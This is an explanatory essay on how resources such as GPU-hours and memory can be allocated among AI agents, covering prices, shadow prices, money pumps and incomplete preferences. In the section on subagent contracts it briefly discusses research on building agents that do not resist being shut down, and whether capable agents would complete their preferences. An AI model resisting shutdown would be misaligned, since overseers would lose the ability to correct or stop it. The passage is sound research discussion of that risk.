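# Single-value signals versus vector-valued schemes for allocating resources among AI agents

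## The question and the terms it needs

Multiagent resource allocation is the problem of dividing limited resources among several agents. The agents here are AI systems that work on a task over many steps. The resources they compete for include processor time, memory, tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and calls to outside tools such as a search engine. A designer can allocate these resources using a single-value signal, such as a bid, which represents an option, a claim or a state of scarcity with one number. Alternatively, the designer can use a vector-valued scheme, which keeps a separate number for each resource or objective. The question is whether scarcity makes it necessary to reduce these numbers to one.

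The numbers of agents involved are already large. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Roughly 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for about 88 hours, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, and company representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for this problem, out of 4.9 million and about 300 billion for all the problems the company tried in the same effort. Navier–Stokes therefore took 55% of the messages but 43% of the tokens, so its share of the effort depends on which of the two is counted.

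People made the main allocation decision in that project. Nearly 100 agents had settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other problems. They could do so because one company ran every agent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the harder case in which the agents answer to many users and organisations, and no single party may have access to the state of the whole system. It suggests auctions and special currencies for agents. In one scenario, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One user cares most about the beach and perhaps a fitness centre, the other about public transport. The assistants bid, and the one that gives way receives a payment it can spend on another request.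 Such proposals draw on Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices let people coordinate without anyone knowing everything.

### Where one number can replace several

In the holiday scenario, a user's several wishes end up as one payment. The reduction could have happened at any of three points: the agent's ranking of its options, the message it sends to others, or the unit in which the system meters resources.

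*Multiagent Resource Allocation* (Endriss, 2006) separates cardinal preferences, where a utility function gives every alternative a number, from ordinal preferences, which record only whether the agent likes one alternative at least as much as another. If an ordinal ranking covers every pair in a finite set of alternatives, some utility function reproduces it. If it leaves some pairs unranked, without treating them as equally good, the agent's preferences are incomplete and no single utility function can represent them. For example, an assistant has incomplete preferences if it can't rank "near the beach, no gym" against "gym, far from the beach".

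An agent's message is separate from its utility function. An agent with a complete utility function can send much more than one number, and an agent without one can still name a bid. In auctions for combinations of items, a basic bid pairs a bundle with a price. In one of Endriss's examples, a bidder offers 3 for item *a*, 3 for item *b*, or 5 for both, and the auctioneer can accept at most one of these offers. The auctioneer learns that the second item adds only 2 to the value of the first, which it could not learn from a single bid of 5 for both. The fuller message requires more communication, though. Twenty distinct items form more than a million bundles, and a bidder whose values follow no pattern would need an entry for nearly every one.

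A common unit is a single measure into which the use of several resources is converted. One example is "gas" on Ethereum, a public blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync by running the same programs. Ethereum's software assigns every operation a fixed quantity of gas, whether the operation mainly uses processing, storage or bandwidth. Another example is a slot in a computing cluster, which bundles some processing power with some memory. In *Dynamic Pricing for Non-fungible Resources*, Diamandis, Evans and colleagues (2022) argue that converting several resources into one unit leaves capacity idle.

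A scheme can compress at one of these places without compressing at the others. A cluster scheduler may take a list of each user's needs, such as processor cores and memory, but no information about what the work is worth. An Ethereum user may have preferences of any shape and still pay in gas. A proof that a sensible agent must rank all its options on one scale would therefore not show that the agent should send only one number to other agents, still less that processing and memory should be measured in the same unit.

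A price vector, meaning a list of prices with one for each resource, is a mixed case. Write *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for the prices, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for the amounts an option needs. Then

cost of the option = *p*₁*a*₁ + *p*₂*a*₂ + … + *p*ₘ*a*ₘ

where *m* is the number of resources. Diamandis and colleagues charge each transaction on a blockchain by this formula. The agent deciding whether to go ahead compares one cost with one value, so at that moment it works with single numbers. Whoever sets the prices has to watch the use of each resource separately.

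Gas resembles a price vector in that it also multiplies amounts by weights and adds them up. But Ethereum's software fixes the weights and varies a single price, so processing and bandwidth become more or less expensive together. Under a price vector, processing can become expensive while bandwidth stays cheap. A common unit could therefore be described as a price vector whose prices stay in fixed proportion.

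### Two resources and two kinds of task

A small example makes the remaining terms concrete. A system has 40 GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of processor that runs most large AI models) and 40 units of memory. Task A needs 3 GPU-hours and 1 unit of memory, or (3, 1) for short, and is worth 2. Task B needs (1, 3) and is worth 1. There are plenty of tasks of both kinds, and an agent can run a fraction of a task for the same fraction of its value. With *a* tasks of kind A and *b* of kind B, the problem is to make 2*a* + *b* as large as possible while

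3*a* + *b* ≤ 40 (GPU-hours)
*a* + 3*b* ≤ 40 (memory)

Running only A exhausts the GPU-hours after 13⅓ tasks, for a value of 26⅔, and leaves two-thirds of the memory unused. Running only B exhausts the memory after 13⅓ tasks, for a value of 13⅓. Running ten of each uses all of both resources, for a value of 30. No plan does better, because adding 5/8 of the GPU constraint to 1/8 of the memory constraint gives 2*a* + *b* ≤ 30.

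Now let one agent own all the A tasks and another all the B tasks. An allocation is Pareto-efficient if nobody can improve it on one count without a loss on another. With *u*ᵢ(*x*) for what agent *i* gets from allocation *x*, the condition is that no feasible *y* exists with

*u*ᵢ(*y*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*x*) for every *i*, and *u*ᵢ(*y*) > *u*ᵢ(*x*) for at least one *i*.

The same definition works if *i* indexes objectives such as speed and accuracy. Running ten A tasks and ten B tasks is Pareto-efficient, with 20 for the owner of A and 10 for the owner of B. Running five of each isn't, because it leaves half of both resources unused. Pareto efficiency rules out such waste but still allows a great many plans. Running only A tasks is also Pareto-efficient, since any B task would take GPU-hours away from A, and so is running only B tasks.

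To pick one of them a designer can use scalarisation, a rule that turns several scores into one. The simplest is a weighted sum:

score of *x* = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

With equal weights, the best plan is ten A tasks and ten B tasks. If the owner of A counts double, the score becomes 4*a* + *b*, which is 50 for ten of each and 53⅓ for A tasks alone, so the best plan has no B tasks. Endriss also lists the egalitarian rule, which scores each allocation by the payoff of the worst-off agent and picks the highest score. Here it picks about 5.7 A tasks and 11.4 B tasks, which gives both owners about 11.4 and leaves more than a quarter of the GPU-hours idle. All three rules reduce an allocation to one number and work with the same capacities, but they choose different plans. The capacities don't determine the weights, so someone has to choose them.

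### What the prices settle and what they leave open

The multipliers 5/8 and 1/8 in the one-line proof are shadow prices. The shadow price of a resource is the extra value the whole system would gain from one more unit of it. If *V* is the value of the best plan, then for small changes in capacity

shadow price of resource *i* = *V*(with one more unit of *i*) − *V*(as things stand)

With 41 GPU-hours, the best plan becomes 10.375 A tasks and 9.875 B tasks, worth 30.625, a gain of 5/8. Adding one unit of memory instead raises the total to 30.125, a gain of 1/8. An extra GPU-hour is worth five times as much to this system as an extra unit of memory, though the system starts with 40 of each.

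These prices can be found without re-solving the problem for every resource. In *Duality*, Van Roy and Mason imagine an outside company that offers to buy a factory's entire capacity. The owner will sell only if the resources that go into each product fetch at least what the product would earn, and the buyer wants to pay as little as possible in total. In the running example, the buyer minimises 40*p*₁ + 40*p*₂ subject to 3*p*₁ + *p*₂ ≥ 2 (for task A) and *p*₁ + 3*p*₂ ≥ 1 (for task B). The solution is *p*₁ = 5/8 and *p*₂ = 1/8, for a total of 25 + 5 = 30, which equals the value of the best plan. Van Roy and Mason show that the two values always match when a linear problem, such as this one, has a best plan.

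At these prices, task A costs 3 × 5/8 + 1/8 = 2 and task B costs 5/8 + 3 × 1/8 = 1, so each task's cost equals its value. McCarl and Spreen (2020) explain in *Duality in Linear Programming* that, in linear problems generally, the value of every activity in the best plan equals the cost of the resources it uses, and a resource that isn't fully used has a price of zero. In Van Roy and Mason's car and truck factory, two of the four limited capacities have a shadow price of zero because the best plan doesn't fill them.

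Two such prices are enough for an agent to decide whether to run a new task, without learning how many other tasks exist or who owns them. Suppose a third kind of task needs (2, 2), which costs 1.5 at the current prices. The agent should run it if it is worth 1.6 but not if it is worth 1.4, because half an A task and half a B task use the same resources and together produce 1.5.

Shadow prices hold only near the current capacities. With memory fixed at 40, a GPU-hour stays worth 5/8 until there are 120 GPU-hours. Past that point, more GPU-hours add nothing, and the shadow price of memory jumps to 2. A problem can also have more than one correct set of shadow prices. McCarl and Spreen give a small example in which one more unit of a resource would add nothing and one unit fewer would lower the optimal value by 2, so the correct shadow price is 0 for an increase and 2 for a decrease.

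A more serious gap opens when the agents choose for themselves. Supporting prices are prices at which every agent is content with the share it gets in a given allocation. If agent *i* has the bundle *x*ᵢ and values it at *v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ), the condition is

*v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *p*·*x*ᵢ ≥ *v*ᵢ(*y*) − *p*·*y* for every bundle *y*

where *p*·*y* is the cost of *y* by the price-vector formula. The prices 5/8 and 1/8 support the plan of ten each. The owner of A makes a surplus of zero on ten tasks and could not make more on any other number. The trouble is that it also makes zero on none, or on thirteen. If the owner of B arrives first and runs 13 tasks, 39 units of memory are gone, one A task still fits, and the total value is 15, half of what was possible. Both owners are exactly as content as under the best plan. The prices identify the worthwhile tasks, but an agent that sees only the prices can't tell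 how many of each to run. Someone who also knows the capacities and everyone's tasks can work it out, because both prices are above zero, so both resources must be used up, and only ten of each does that.

*Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* (Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem for indivisible goods. In its simplest example, there are as many buyers as goods. Each buyer wants one good, and values a good of its own and one popular good equally. The lowest prices that support the best allocation are all zero, and at those prices every buyer may ask for the popular good. The paper's main result is that if the buyers' values avoid certain exact coincidences, then at the lowest supporting prices demand for each good exceeds supply by at most one buyer, however the buyers break ties. This excess is small when a good comes in thousands of copies. The guarantee doesn't cover the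 running example, because there all tasks of a kind have the same value, and a task needs its resources together, which the buyers in the paper's model do not.

Diminishing returns would help. If each further A task were worth a little less than the one before, the owner of those tasks would know when to stop, and the price would also determine the quantity. Where ties remain, the order in which buyers arrive can cause a lasting loss of value. *The Invisible Hand of Dynamic Market Pricing* (2015) describes a market of three buyers and three items in which no fixed prices can guarantee more than two-thirds of the best total value when buyers arrive one after another. A system that relies on prices may therefore still need a quota, a queue or a scheduler to set the quantities.

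### What different kinds of evidence can show

Whether one number is enough is a separate question for the ranking, the message and the meter, and the kind of evidence differs. Choice theory can establish whether an agent with incomplete preferences must waste resources or accept bad trades. Its proofs cover every agent that fits the assumptions, so much of the dispute is about the assumptions. Communication theory can set a minimum on the information that agents must exchange before anyone can find a good allocation. In optimisation theory, one counterexample can refute the claim that suitable prices or weights always exist, but it doesn't show how often such cases occur in practice.

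In an experiment, a researcher can train the same learning agents once with a single reward and once with several, and attribute any difference in the results to the reward. Tests with language-model agents can show whether the agents bid sensibly with only one number or keep to a shared budget, though a result for one model may not hold for its successor. Computing clusters and blockchains have run for years under real load, with users who look for ways to profit from a badly chosen unit. But their operators usually change several things at once, so it is harder to tell whether an improvement came from the number of prices or limits.

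## Choice theory: must an agent with scarce resources rank everything on one scale?

An agent with a limited budget gives up some things to get others, and every such choice implies a rate of exchange between them. The best-known argument that a sensible agent must rank everything on one scale starts from these rates. Yudkowsky (2017) makes this argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* using the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other hospital needs. The example comes from an experiment in 2000, where most subjects got angry at Robert for even considering the choice. Yudkowsky assumes that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, counts every life equally and cares about money only for what it buys.

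### One budget and one exchange rate

Robert's list also includes a dialysis machine, which costs $100,000 and will save three lives. If ten machines would save three lives each, moving $1,000,000 from transplants to dialysis loses one life and saves 30. Usually each further purchase helps less than the last, so suppose that one department saves 20√*x* lives with *x* million dollars and another saves 10√*y* lives with *y* million. Robert has $125 million to divide between them.

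With $25 million for the first department and $100 million for the second, each saves 100 lives. Another million would save about two more lives in the first department, while taking a million from the second would lose about half a life, so Robert should move money from the second to the first. The gain from each further million shrinks, reaching zero when the first has $100 million and the second has $25 million. Together the departments then save 250 lives instead of 200, and the last million in each saves one life.

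The same reasoning applies to any number of departments. If two of them save lives at different rates, moving money from one to the other can save more lives with the same total. An administrator who can't save more lives with the same budget must therefore be spending as if a life had a single price, here $1 million. Robert need not have such a figure in mind. Yudkowsky imagines that Robert accepts every option below $500,000 a life and rejects every option above $600,000, with no options in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 then describe his behaviour equally well.

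If Robert cares about several things, the argument also fixes their relative values. Suppose he gives up eight old people in one ward to save two children, and gives up two children in another ward to save four old people. Together, these choices save no additional children and lose four old people. To avoid this, he must trade children against old people at the same rate in both wards, even if no money can move between them.

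The argument works only if Robert's spending comes in small enough pieces. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Robert has $4 million left and can't afford an option that saves 15 lives for $5 million, so he takes one that saves eight lives for $4 million, which is fewer lives per dollar. This departs only slightly from a single price, but when the options are large and indivisible, some Pareto-efficient plans are not the best under any weighted sum. The argument also requires a fixed list of the things Robert values. If he may care about which ward a life is saved in and on which day, almost any pattern of spending counts as efficient.

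The argument doesn't establish which rate is right. Robert could value a child at two old people or at ten, and either rate avoids waste if he applies it everywhere. The price of a life also changes with the budget. With a quarter of the money, $31.25 million, the best split is $25 million and $6.25 million. The last million in each department then saves two lives, so the price of a life halves to $500,000.

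A further limit matters more for computing resources. Robert faces only one scarcity, because money can buy everything on his list. In the example of GPU-hours and memory, neither resource could be converted into the other, and the best plan had two shadow prices, 5/8 and 1/8. Efficient allocation there requires one scale for the value of tasks but a separate shadow price for each resource.

### A gap between two options and a sure loss

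Robert could reach an efficient pattern of spending without ranking the options first. He might adjust the plan until he could see no way to save another life, and only then could someone infer a price from it. The stronger claim is that before an agent acts, it must be able to rank every pair of options or be indifferent between them. Philosophers call this requirement completeness and defend it with money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent paying for something it could have kept for free.

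The simplest money pump exploits circular preferences. Yudkowsky's example is someone who prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple and mushroom to onion. This person pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then trades pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, and ends up with the original pizza and one penny less. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows that foreseeing the trades doesn't help such a person, because an exploiter can arrange the offers so that paying at the start looks better than what would follow from refusing.

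Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. Suppose an agent prefers neither 10 GPU-hours nor 10 units of memory to the other. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer 11 GPU-hours to the memory. If it still has no preference after the extra GPU-hour is added, it has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. Small changes of this kind are the usual test for incompleteness. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness, and finds that the tests need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

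Suppose the agent has such a gap between any number of GPU-hours from 8 to 11 and either 9 or 10 units of memory. Three options are enough for a pump. The agent starts with 10 GPU-hours, and a trader offers 10 units of memory for them. The agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer the GPU-hours. The trader then offers 9 GPU-hours for the memory, and the agent may accept again, since it doesn't prefer the memory. It ends up with 9 GPU-hours when it could have kept 10.

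At neither step did the agent's preferences require it to accept. It might have stopped after the first trade, leaving the trader with no profit. Gustafsson therefore calls this pump non-forcing. He also argues that a careful agent would refuse the first trade, because the trade could lead to something worse than 10 GPU-hours and can't lead to anything better. He then builds a second pump in which this caution causes the loss. In terms of the two resources, the agent starts with 10 GPU-hours and receives up to four offers, and each time it accepts or keeps what it has:

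1. 9 GPU-hours
2. 8 GPU-hours
3. 10 units of memory
4. 9 units of memory

Accepting any offer ends the series, and the agent knows the whole list in advance, so it reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where it might keep its 10 GPU-hours or take 9 units of memory. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending up with 9 units of memory instead of 10, with no chance of anything it prefers to 10 units of memory, so a cautious agent would accept. At the second offer, it is then choosing between 8 GPU-hours now and 10 units of memory later, and it could choose either because it has no preference between them. Refusing the first offer thus risks ending up with 8 GPU-hours instead of 9, with no chance of anything it prefers to 9 GPU-hours. The cautious agent therefore accepts the first offer and ends up with 9 GPU-hours, though it could have kept 10 by refusing all four.

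This is a real sure loss, and the agent follows its own rule at every step. But the rule makes the agent guard against choices that it could decide not to make. It also depends on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability: only the options still open should affect a choice, not those the agent has already passed up. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best money pumps against circular preferences.

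An agent can have complete preferences without storing a ranking of every pair of options. Gustafsson compares such an agent to a calculator, which can work out any sum on request without storing the answers. An AI agent could likewise run a procedure that ranks any two allocations it is given.

Yet even complete preferences can't always be represented by a single number. A scheduler might prefer any gain in capacity for safety monitoring, however small, to any gain in capacity for other work. If capacity varies continuously, no real-valued utility function reproduces this ranking. Whatever finite weight monitoring gets, a small enough gain in it could be outweighed by a gain in other work. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recommends this kind of strict priority for an instruction to shut down, and suggests it for a developer's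 instructions over a user's. The continuity axiom rules out such priorities, but the argument Gustafsson finds for it is only "almost" a money pump.

### A committee in which every member has a veto

An agent can also avoid the pumps by keeping what it has whenever it has no preference between that and the alternative. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that keeps pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom. Wentworth models this agent as a committee of two, where one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and both must agree to any change.

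This committee's preferences form a diamond, with plain cheese at the bottom, pepperoni on the left, mushroom on the right and a pizza with both toppings at the top. An arrow runs up each side to the better pizza, but no arrow joins pepperoni and mushroom. Each pizza has two coordinates, one for each member's utility. Plain is (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1). The committee prefers a new pizza to its current one when the switch would be a Pareto improvement, meaning that neither coordinate falls and at least one rises.

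The order dimension is the smallest number of coordinates that reproduces every arrow without adding any. The diamond needs two, because a single coordinate always either ranks two points or ties them.

The order dimension can be small even when many options are unranked. Ten options with no ranking among them need only two members, one that ranks them from first to tenth and one that ranks them in reverse. Bundles of resources can need more. If an agent knows only that more of each resource is better, describing its preferences over bundles of *m* resources takes *m* utility functions. Wentworth notes that the dimension is always finite when the number of options is finite.

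The theory of incomplete preferences is much older than the debate about AI agents. *Money-Pump Arguments* recounts an example that Robert Aumann gave in 1962. Someone prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely, but has no exact probability at which the preference flips. Two utility functions can produce this pattern. Both assign 0 to coffee and 1 to tea, but one assigns 0.4 to cocoa and the other 0.6. If the chance of tea is below 40%, cocoa has the higher expected utility on both functions. Above 60%, the lottery does. In between, the two functions rank the options differently, so the person prefers neither. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau (2006) proves a general result of this type by dropping completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's standard axioms for choice under uncertainty. The remaining axioms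 describe an agent with a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one. Incomplete preferences can therefore be represented precisely, but this takes several numbers for each option.

Wentworth's committee never suffers a sure loss, because it accepts a change only if no member ends up worse off. It therefore refuses to swap 10 GPU-hours for memory, and it refuses all four of Gustafsson's offers. The same rule also makes it miss gains. If the trader would give 10 units of memory for the 10 GPU-hours and then 11 GPU-hours for the memory, the committee still refuses the first swap and keeps 10 GPU-hours instead of ending up with 11.

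### An agent that remembers what it turned down

Yudkowsky presents the hospital argument as one of a large family of "coherence theorems" that lead from the avoidance of waste to a consistent utility function. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems that people usually cite and found that none of them does this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness is one of those axioms, so the theorem can't be a reason to accept it. Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem have the same form. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that do worse than another in some circumstances and better in none, but it too assumes complete preferences.

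Thornley is right about these theorems, and the hospital argument doesn't show that an agent must have a settled rate either. It proves that an efficient pattern of spending fits some rate, but an agent without a settled rate can still spend efficiently by picking one of the efficient patterns arbitrarily.

Thornley proposes that the agent avoid the money pumps by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has swapped 10 GPU-hours for memory will then refuse to trade the memory for 9 GPU-hours, because it gave up 10. This doesn't go against its preferences, since the policy only decides between options when the agent prefers neither, as with the memory and 9 GPU-hours. The agent must know which trades are coming and reason backwards from them, and its strict preferences must not conflict. An agent that loses out because of an offer it couldn't foresee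 lacks information, but its preferences needn't be at fault.

Gustafsson's four offers don't trap an agent that plans this way. It can rely on itself not to take 9 units of memory after refusing 10, so it doesn't need to guard against doing so. It also rejects the plan that ends with 9 GPU-hours, because another available plan ends with 10.

The agent gives up decision-tree separability, because its choices now depend on its past trades. If it is offered 10 units of memory or 9 GPU-hours with no earlier trades, it may choose either, but if it has already given up 10 GPU-hours for the memory, it will keep the memory. Gustafsson considers the lost 10 GPU-hours a sunk cost, which should no longer affect the choice. That objection has some force as a claim about what is rational for a person, but a designer of software agents has less reason to worry about it, because a log of past offers is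 very easy to keep. The log does have to cover everyone who trades on the same account. If one assistant swaps a user's 10 GPU-hours for memory, and a second assistant that can't see the log swaps the memory for 9 GPU-hours, the user has been money-pumped, losing one GPU-hour for nothing.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns the idea into a formal rule and proves that an agent following it never chooses a plan when a strictly better one is available. The proof covers decisions with and without chance events. Petersen also shows that a slightly simpler rule fails. The agent has to compare its remaining plans with the ones it could have followed earlier.

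### Whether the committee would sign a contract

Wentworth later changed his mind about the committee. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that a group with vetoes can do better for all its members by making a contract, and that the contract gives the group complete preferences. They credit the argument to Nate Soares. This matters for AI safety because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being shut down. His plan would be less likely to work if capable agents tended to complete their preferences.

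In one example, John and David share a pizza and score the toppings, with higher scores for toppings they like more. David gives mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John gives anchovy 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. Under the contract, each gives up his veto on one of these moves.

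A simplified case shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the two are equally likely to start with mushroom or with anchovy, and receive one offer. If they have mushroom they can swap it for anchovy, and if they have anchovy they can swap it for pepperoni. They have four possible policies:

| Policy | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept only mushroom to anchovy | 3 | 1 |
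| Accept only anchovy to pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 |

Accepting both swaps is better for both of them than refusing both, because they get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni instead of mushroom.

The contract sometimes needs a random element. If they start with anchovy three times out of four, accepting both swaps would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. But if David agrees to let anchovy become pepperoni only one time in three, at random, the share of anchovy again stays the same and each gains 0.25. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a bargain is always available when a group prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Groups without this pattern already behave as if they had a single utility function, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only these groups have nothing left to gain.

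Thornley argues that the loss comes from the veto rule, not the incomplete preferences. An agent can instead compare whole plans and choose freely among those that are Pareto-efficient by its own utility functions. In the table, this rule excludes only the double refusal. The agent gets what the contract would have given it, or something neither better nor worse, and still does not rank the other three policies.

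Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. The rule can still be applied if the agent has probabilities for future offers. Suppose that John and David have mushroom, can swap it for anchovy now, and may later be able to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. David wants to make the first swap either way. If they make it, John goes from 2 to an average of 1 + 2*q*, where *q* is the probability that the later offer comes and they accept it. If *q* is above one half, both gain on average, so under the rule they should swap. If *q* is below one half, John loses on average, so refusing is a mistake only by David's standards.

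Someone might still object that even when *q* is small, swapping is never worse in the end and sometimes better. If the later offer comes they get pepperoni, which beats mushroom, and if it doesn't they have anchovy, which neither beats mushroom nor loses to it. Francis and Gustafsson show that this way of comparing gambles goes in circles. Take options *A*, *B* and an improved version *A*⁺, with no preference between *B* and either of the others, and three equally likely states of the world:

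| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G*₁ | *A*⁺ | *B* | *A* |
| *G*₂ | *A* | *A*⁺ | *B* |
| *G*₃ | *B* | *A* | *A*⁺ |

The agent prefers the result of *G*₁ to that of *G*₂ in the first state and does not prefer the result of *G*₂ in any other state. In the same way, *G*₂ beats *G*₃ and *G*₃ beats *G*₁, yet all three gambles offer the same chances of the same results. An agent that followed this rule would be open to the simplest kind of money pump.

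Both sides are partly right. Each of the three remaining policies in the table is the best one for some weighting of David's and John's utilities. For example, accepting both swaps is best if David's weight is between one third and two thirds of the total. Anyone who watched the pair follow an efficient policy could therefore describe them as maximising a single utility function, much as an observer could infer a price on a life from Robert's spending. But the pair can follow one policy today and another next week, in a separate set of decisions, without having settled on a permanent weighting.

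Petersen proves limits on how far repeated choices of this kind can complete the preferences of an agent that doesn't know all its future options. If no new options appear, the agent's preferences don't become any more complete. If new ones do appear, the number of mutually unranked options limits how much more complete the preferences can become. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule standing between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along.

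The contract argument is stronger when the agent that trades is short-sighted and somebody else designs it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their pizza buyers are oddly inconsistent, because they ignore the future while trading but plan for it while signing the contract. That description fits a simple bidding agent whose developer tunes its behaviour in advance. The developer can see that double refusals lose value over thousands of trades, and giving the agent a complete ranking may be the easiest repair, since it needs no log or planning. Thornley, who argues the other side, also admits that an agent with a gap between two options has no obvious reason to keep the gap, since acquiring a preference there wouldn't lead it to do anything it now disprefers.

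### A market with one set of prices and no single utility function

The same dispute arises for a whole system of agents. Even if each agent has a complete utility function and all of them face the same prices, the system can still behave in a way that no single utility function over its total resources describes. Wentworth attributes this to a hidden variable, the distribution of wealth among the agents. It determines whose preferences count when an offer comes in, and an outsider who sees only prices and total resources can't observe it.

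Suppose two agents have 20 GPU-hours and 20 units of memory between them. The first can use either resource equally well and values *g* GPU-hours and *m* units of memory at *g* + *m*. The second needs both together and values them at *g* × *m*. If each agent holds equal numbers of GPU-hours and memory units, neither has any reason to trade at an exchange rate of one GPU-hour per memory unit, whatever its share of the total.

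Now an outsider offers 15 GPU-hours for 10 units of memory. If the first agent owns 19 of each resource and the second owns one of each, the first agent accepts, because its value rises from 38 to 43. If the holdings are swapped, the system refuses, because the second agent's value would fall from 19 × 19 = 361 to 34 × 9 = 306. Even if it then bought one unit of memory from the first agent for a GPU-hour, its value would be only 33 × 10 = 330. The system therefore gives opposite answers in the two cases, although the totals, the price and the offer are the same.

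One reply is that a system with no utility function over the totals could still have one over who holds what. But a market in which every trader has a veto will often lack that too. Suppose an outsider will toss a coin and propose either that the first agent gain 1,000 GPU-hours and the second lose one, or the reverse. If the agents wait for the toss, the one that stands to lose will refuse, and neither gains anything. If they agree beforehand to accept either proposal, each gains 499.5 GPU-hours on average. Soares argues that capable agents would find such agreements, and that with enough of them the market would come to act like one agent.

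Wentworth and Lorell argue, as a challenge to economists, that if real markets don't act like a single agent, somebody should be able to earn money by arranging the missing contracts. Three obstacles may have prevented this. The agents have to expect roughly the same offers, or they won't agree on what the contract is worth. Somebody has to hold the loser of the toss to the deal. And the agents have to agree on how to share the gain, which their utility functions alone can't determine, because doubling every number in one agent's utility function would double its weight in a sum without changing its choices. A company that runs all the agents can choose the weights and enforce the result, but agents that work for different users have to bargain over the weights and how to enforce the deal.

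## Communication theory: how much agents must tell each other

Agents that work for different users also start out with different information. Each knows its own tasks and what they are worth, but not how badly the others currently need memory. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, saw this as the central problem of any economy. Many separate people hold the facts that determine the best use of resources, and much of what they know is too local and short-lived to reach a planner in time. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because a source of supply has disappeared or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Tens of thousands of users then economise on tin without knowing which of the two happened, and the change spreads to tin's substitutes and to the substitutes of those. Hayek compared producers who follow prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

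Hayek describes a separate signal of scarcity for each resource, rather than a single signal for all of them. He wrote that even a planner who knew everything would have to work by "attaching to each kind of scarce resource a numerical index". He also complained that a central authority's statistics lump together items with differences in location or quality that may matter for a particular decision. The same complaint applies to a common unit that merges processing with memory.

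### Counting the numbers in a price system

Hayek claimed without proof that prices are an economical way to communicate. Economists later proved this for convex economies, in which goods are divisible and an agent becomes less willing to swap one good for another the more it has already swapped. *Organization Structure* (Marschak, 2006) describes the competitive price process as an announcement of a price for each good and a trade for each agent, which every agent then checks. An agent accepts if the prices match the rates at which it would swap goods after its trade. If all the agents accept, they all value the goods at the same rates, so the allocation is Pareto-efficient.

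Suppose there are *N* agents and *L* goods. One good serves as money and has a price of 1, which leaves *L* − 1 prices to announce. An agent's trade in the money good follows from what it pays and receives for the others. The last agent's trades follow from everyone else's, because purchases must equal sales. The announcement therefore needs

(*L* − 1) prices + (*N* − 1)(*L* − 1) quantities = *N*(*L* − 1) numbers.

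When 1,000 agents trade credits, GPU-hours and memory, there are 2 prices and 1,998 quantities to communicate. Each agent needs only the two prices and its own two quantities, whereas describing its whole utility function would take infinitely many numbers.

Leonid Hurwicz, and Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, proved in the 1970s that no continuous process can verify efficiency with fewer numbers than the price process. Segal gives a short argument for this in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, using only agents that spend a fixed share of their budget on each good. With *L* goods, *L* − 1 shares describe one such agent, so *N*(*L* − 1) shares describe an economy of *N* agents. No two of these economies can share an announcement, so the announcements must vary in at least *N*(*L* − 1) dimensions. The result does not cover the trivial case of giving everything to a single agent, which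 is Pareto-efficient and requires no communication. James Jordan later showed that the price process is the only one that achieves this minimum while leaving every agent at least as well off as before.

The result supports using prices, but one price is enough only when there is one good besides money. Most of the announcement consists of quantities. In Marschak's version for a firm, managers share *L* resources and an allocator knows how much of each is available. The announcement has *L* prices, plus *L* quantities for each manager. For the two owners of A and B tasks, it would contain the prices 5/8 and 1/8 and the bundles (30, 10) and (10, 30). Each owner checks that no other bundle would leave it better off at those prices, and the allocator checks that the bundles add up to 40 of each resource.

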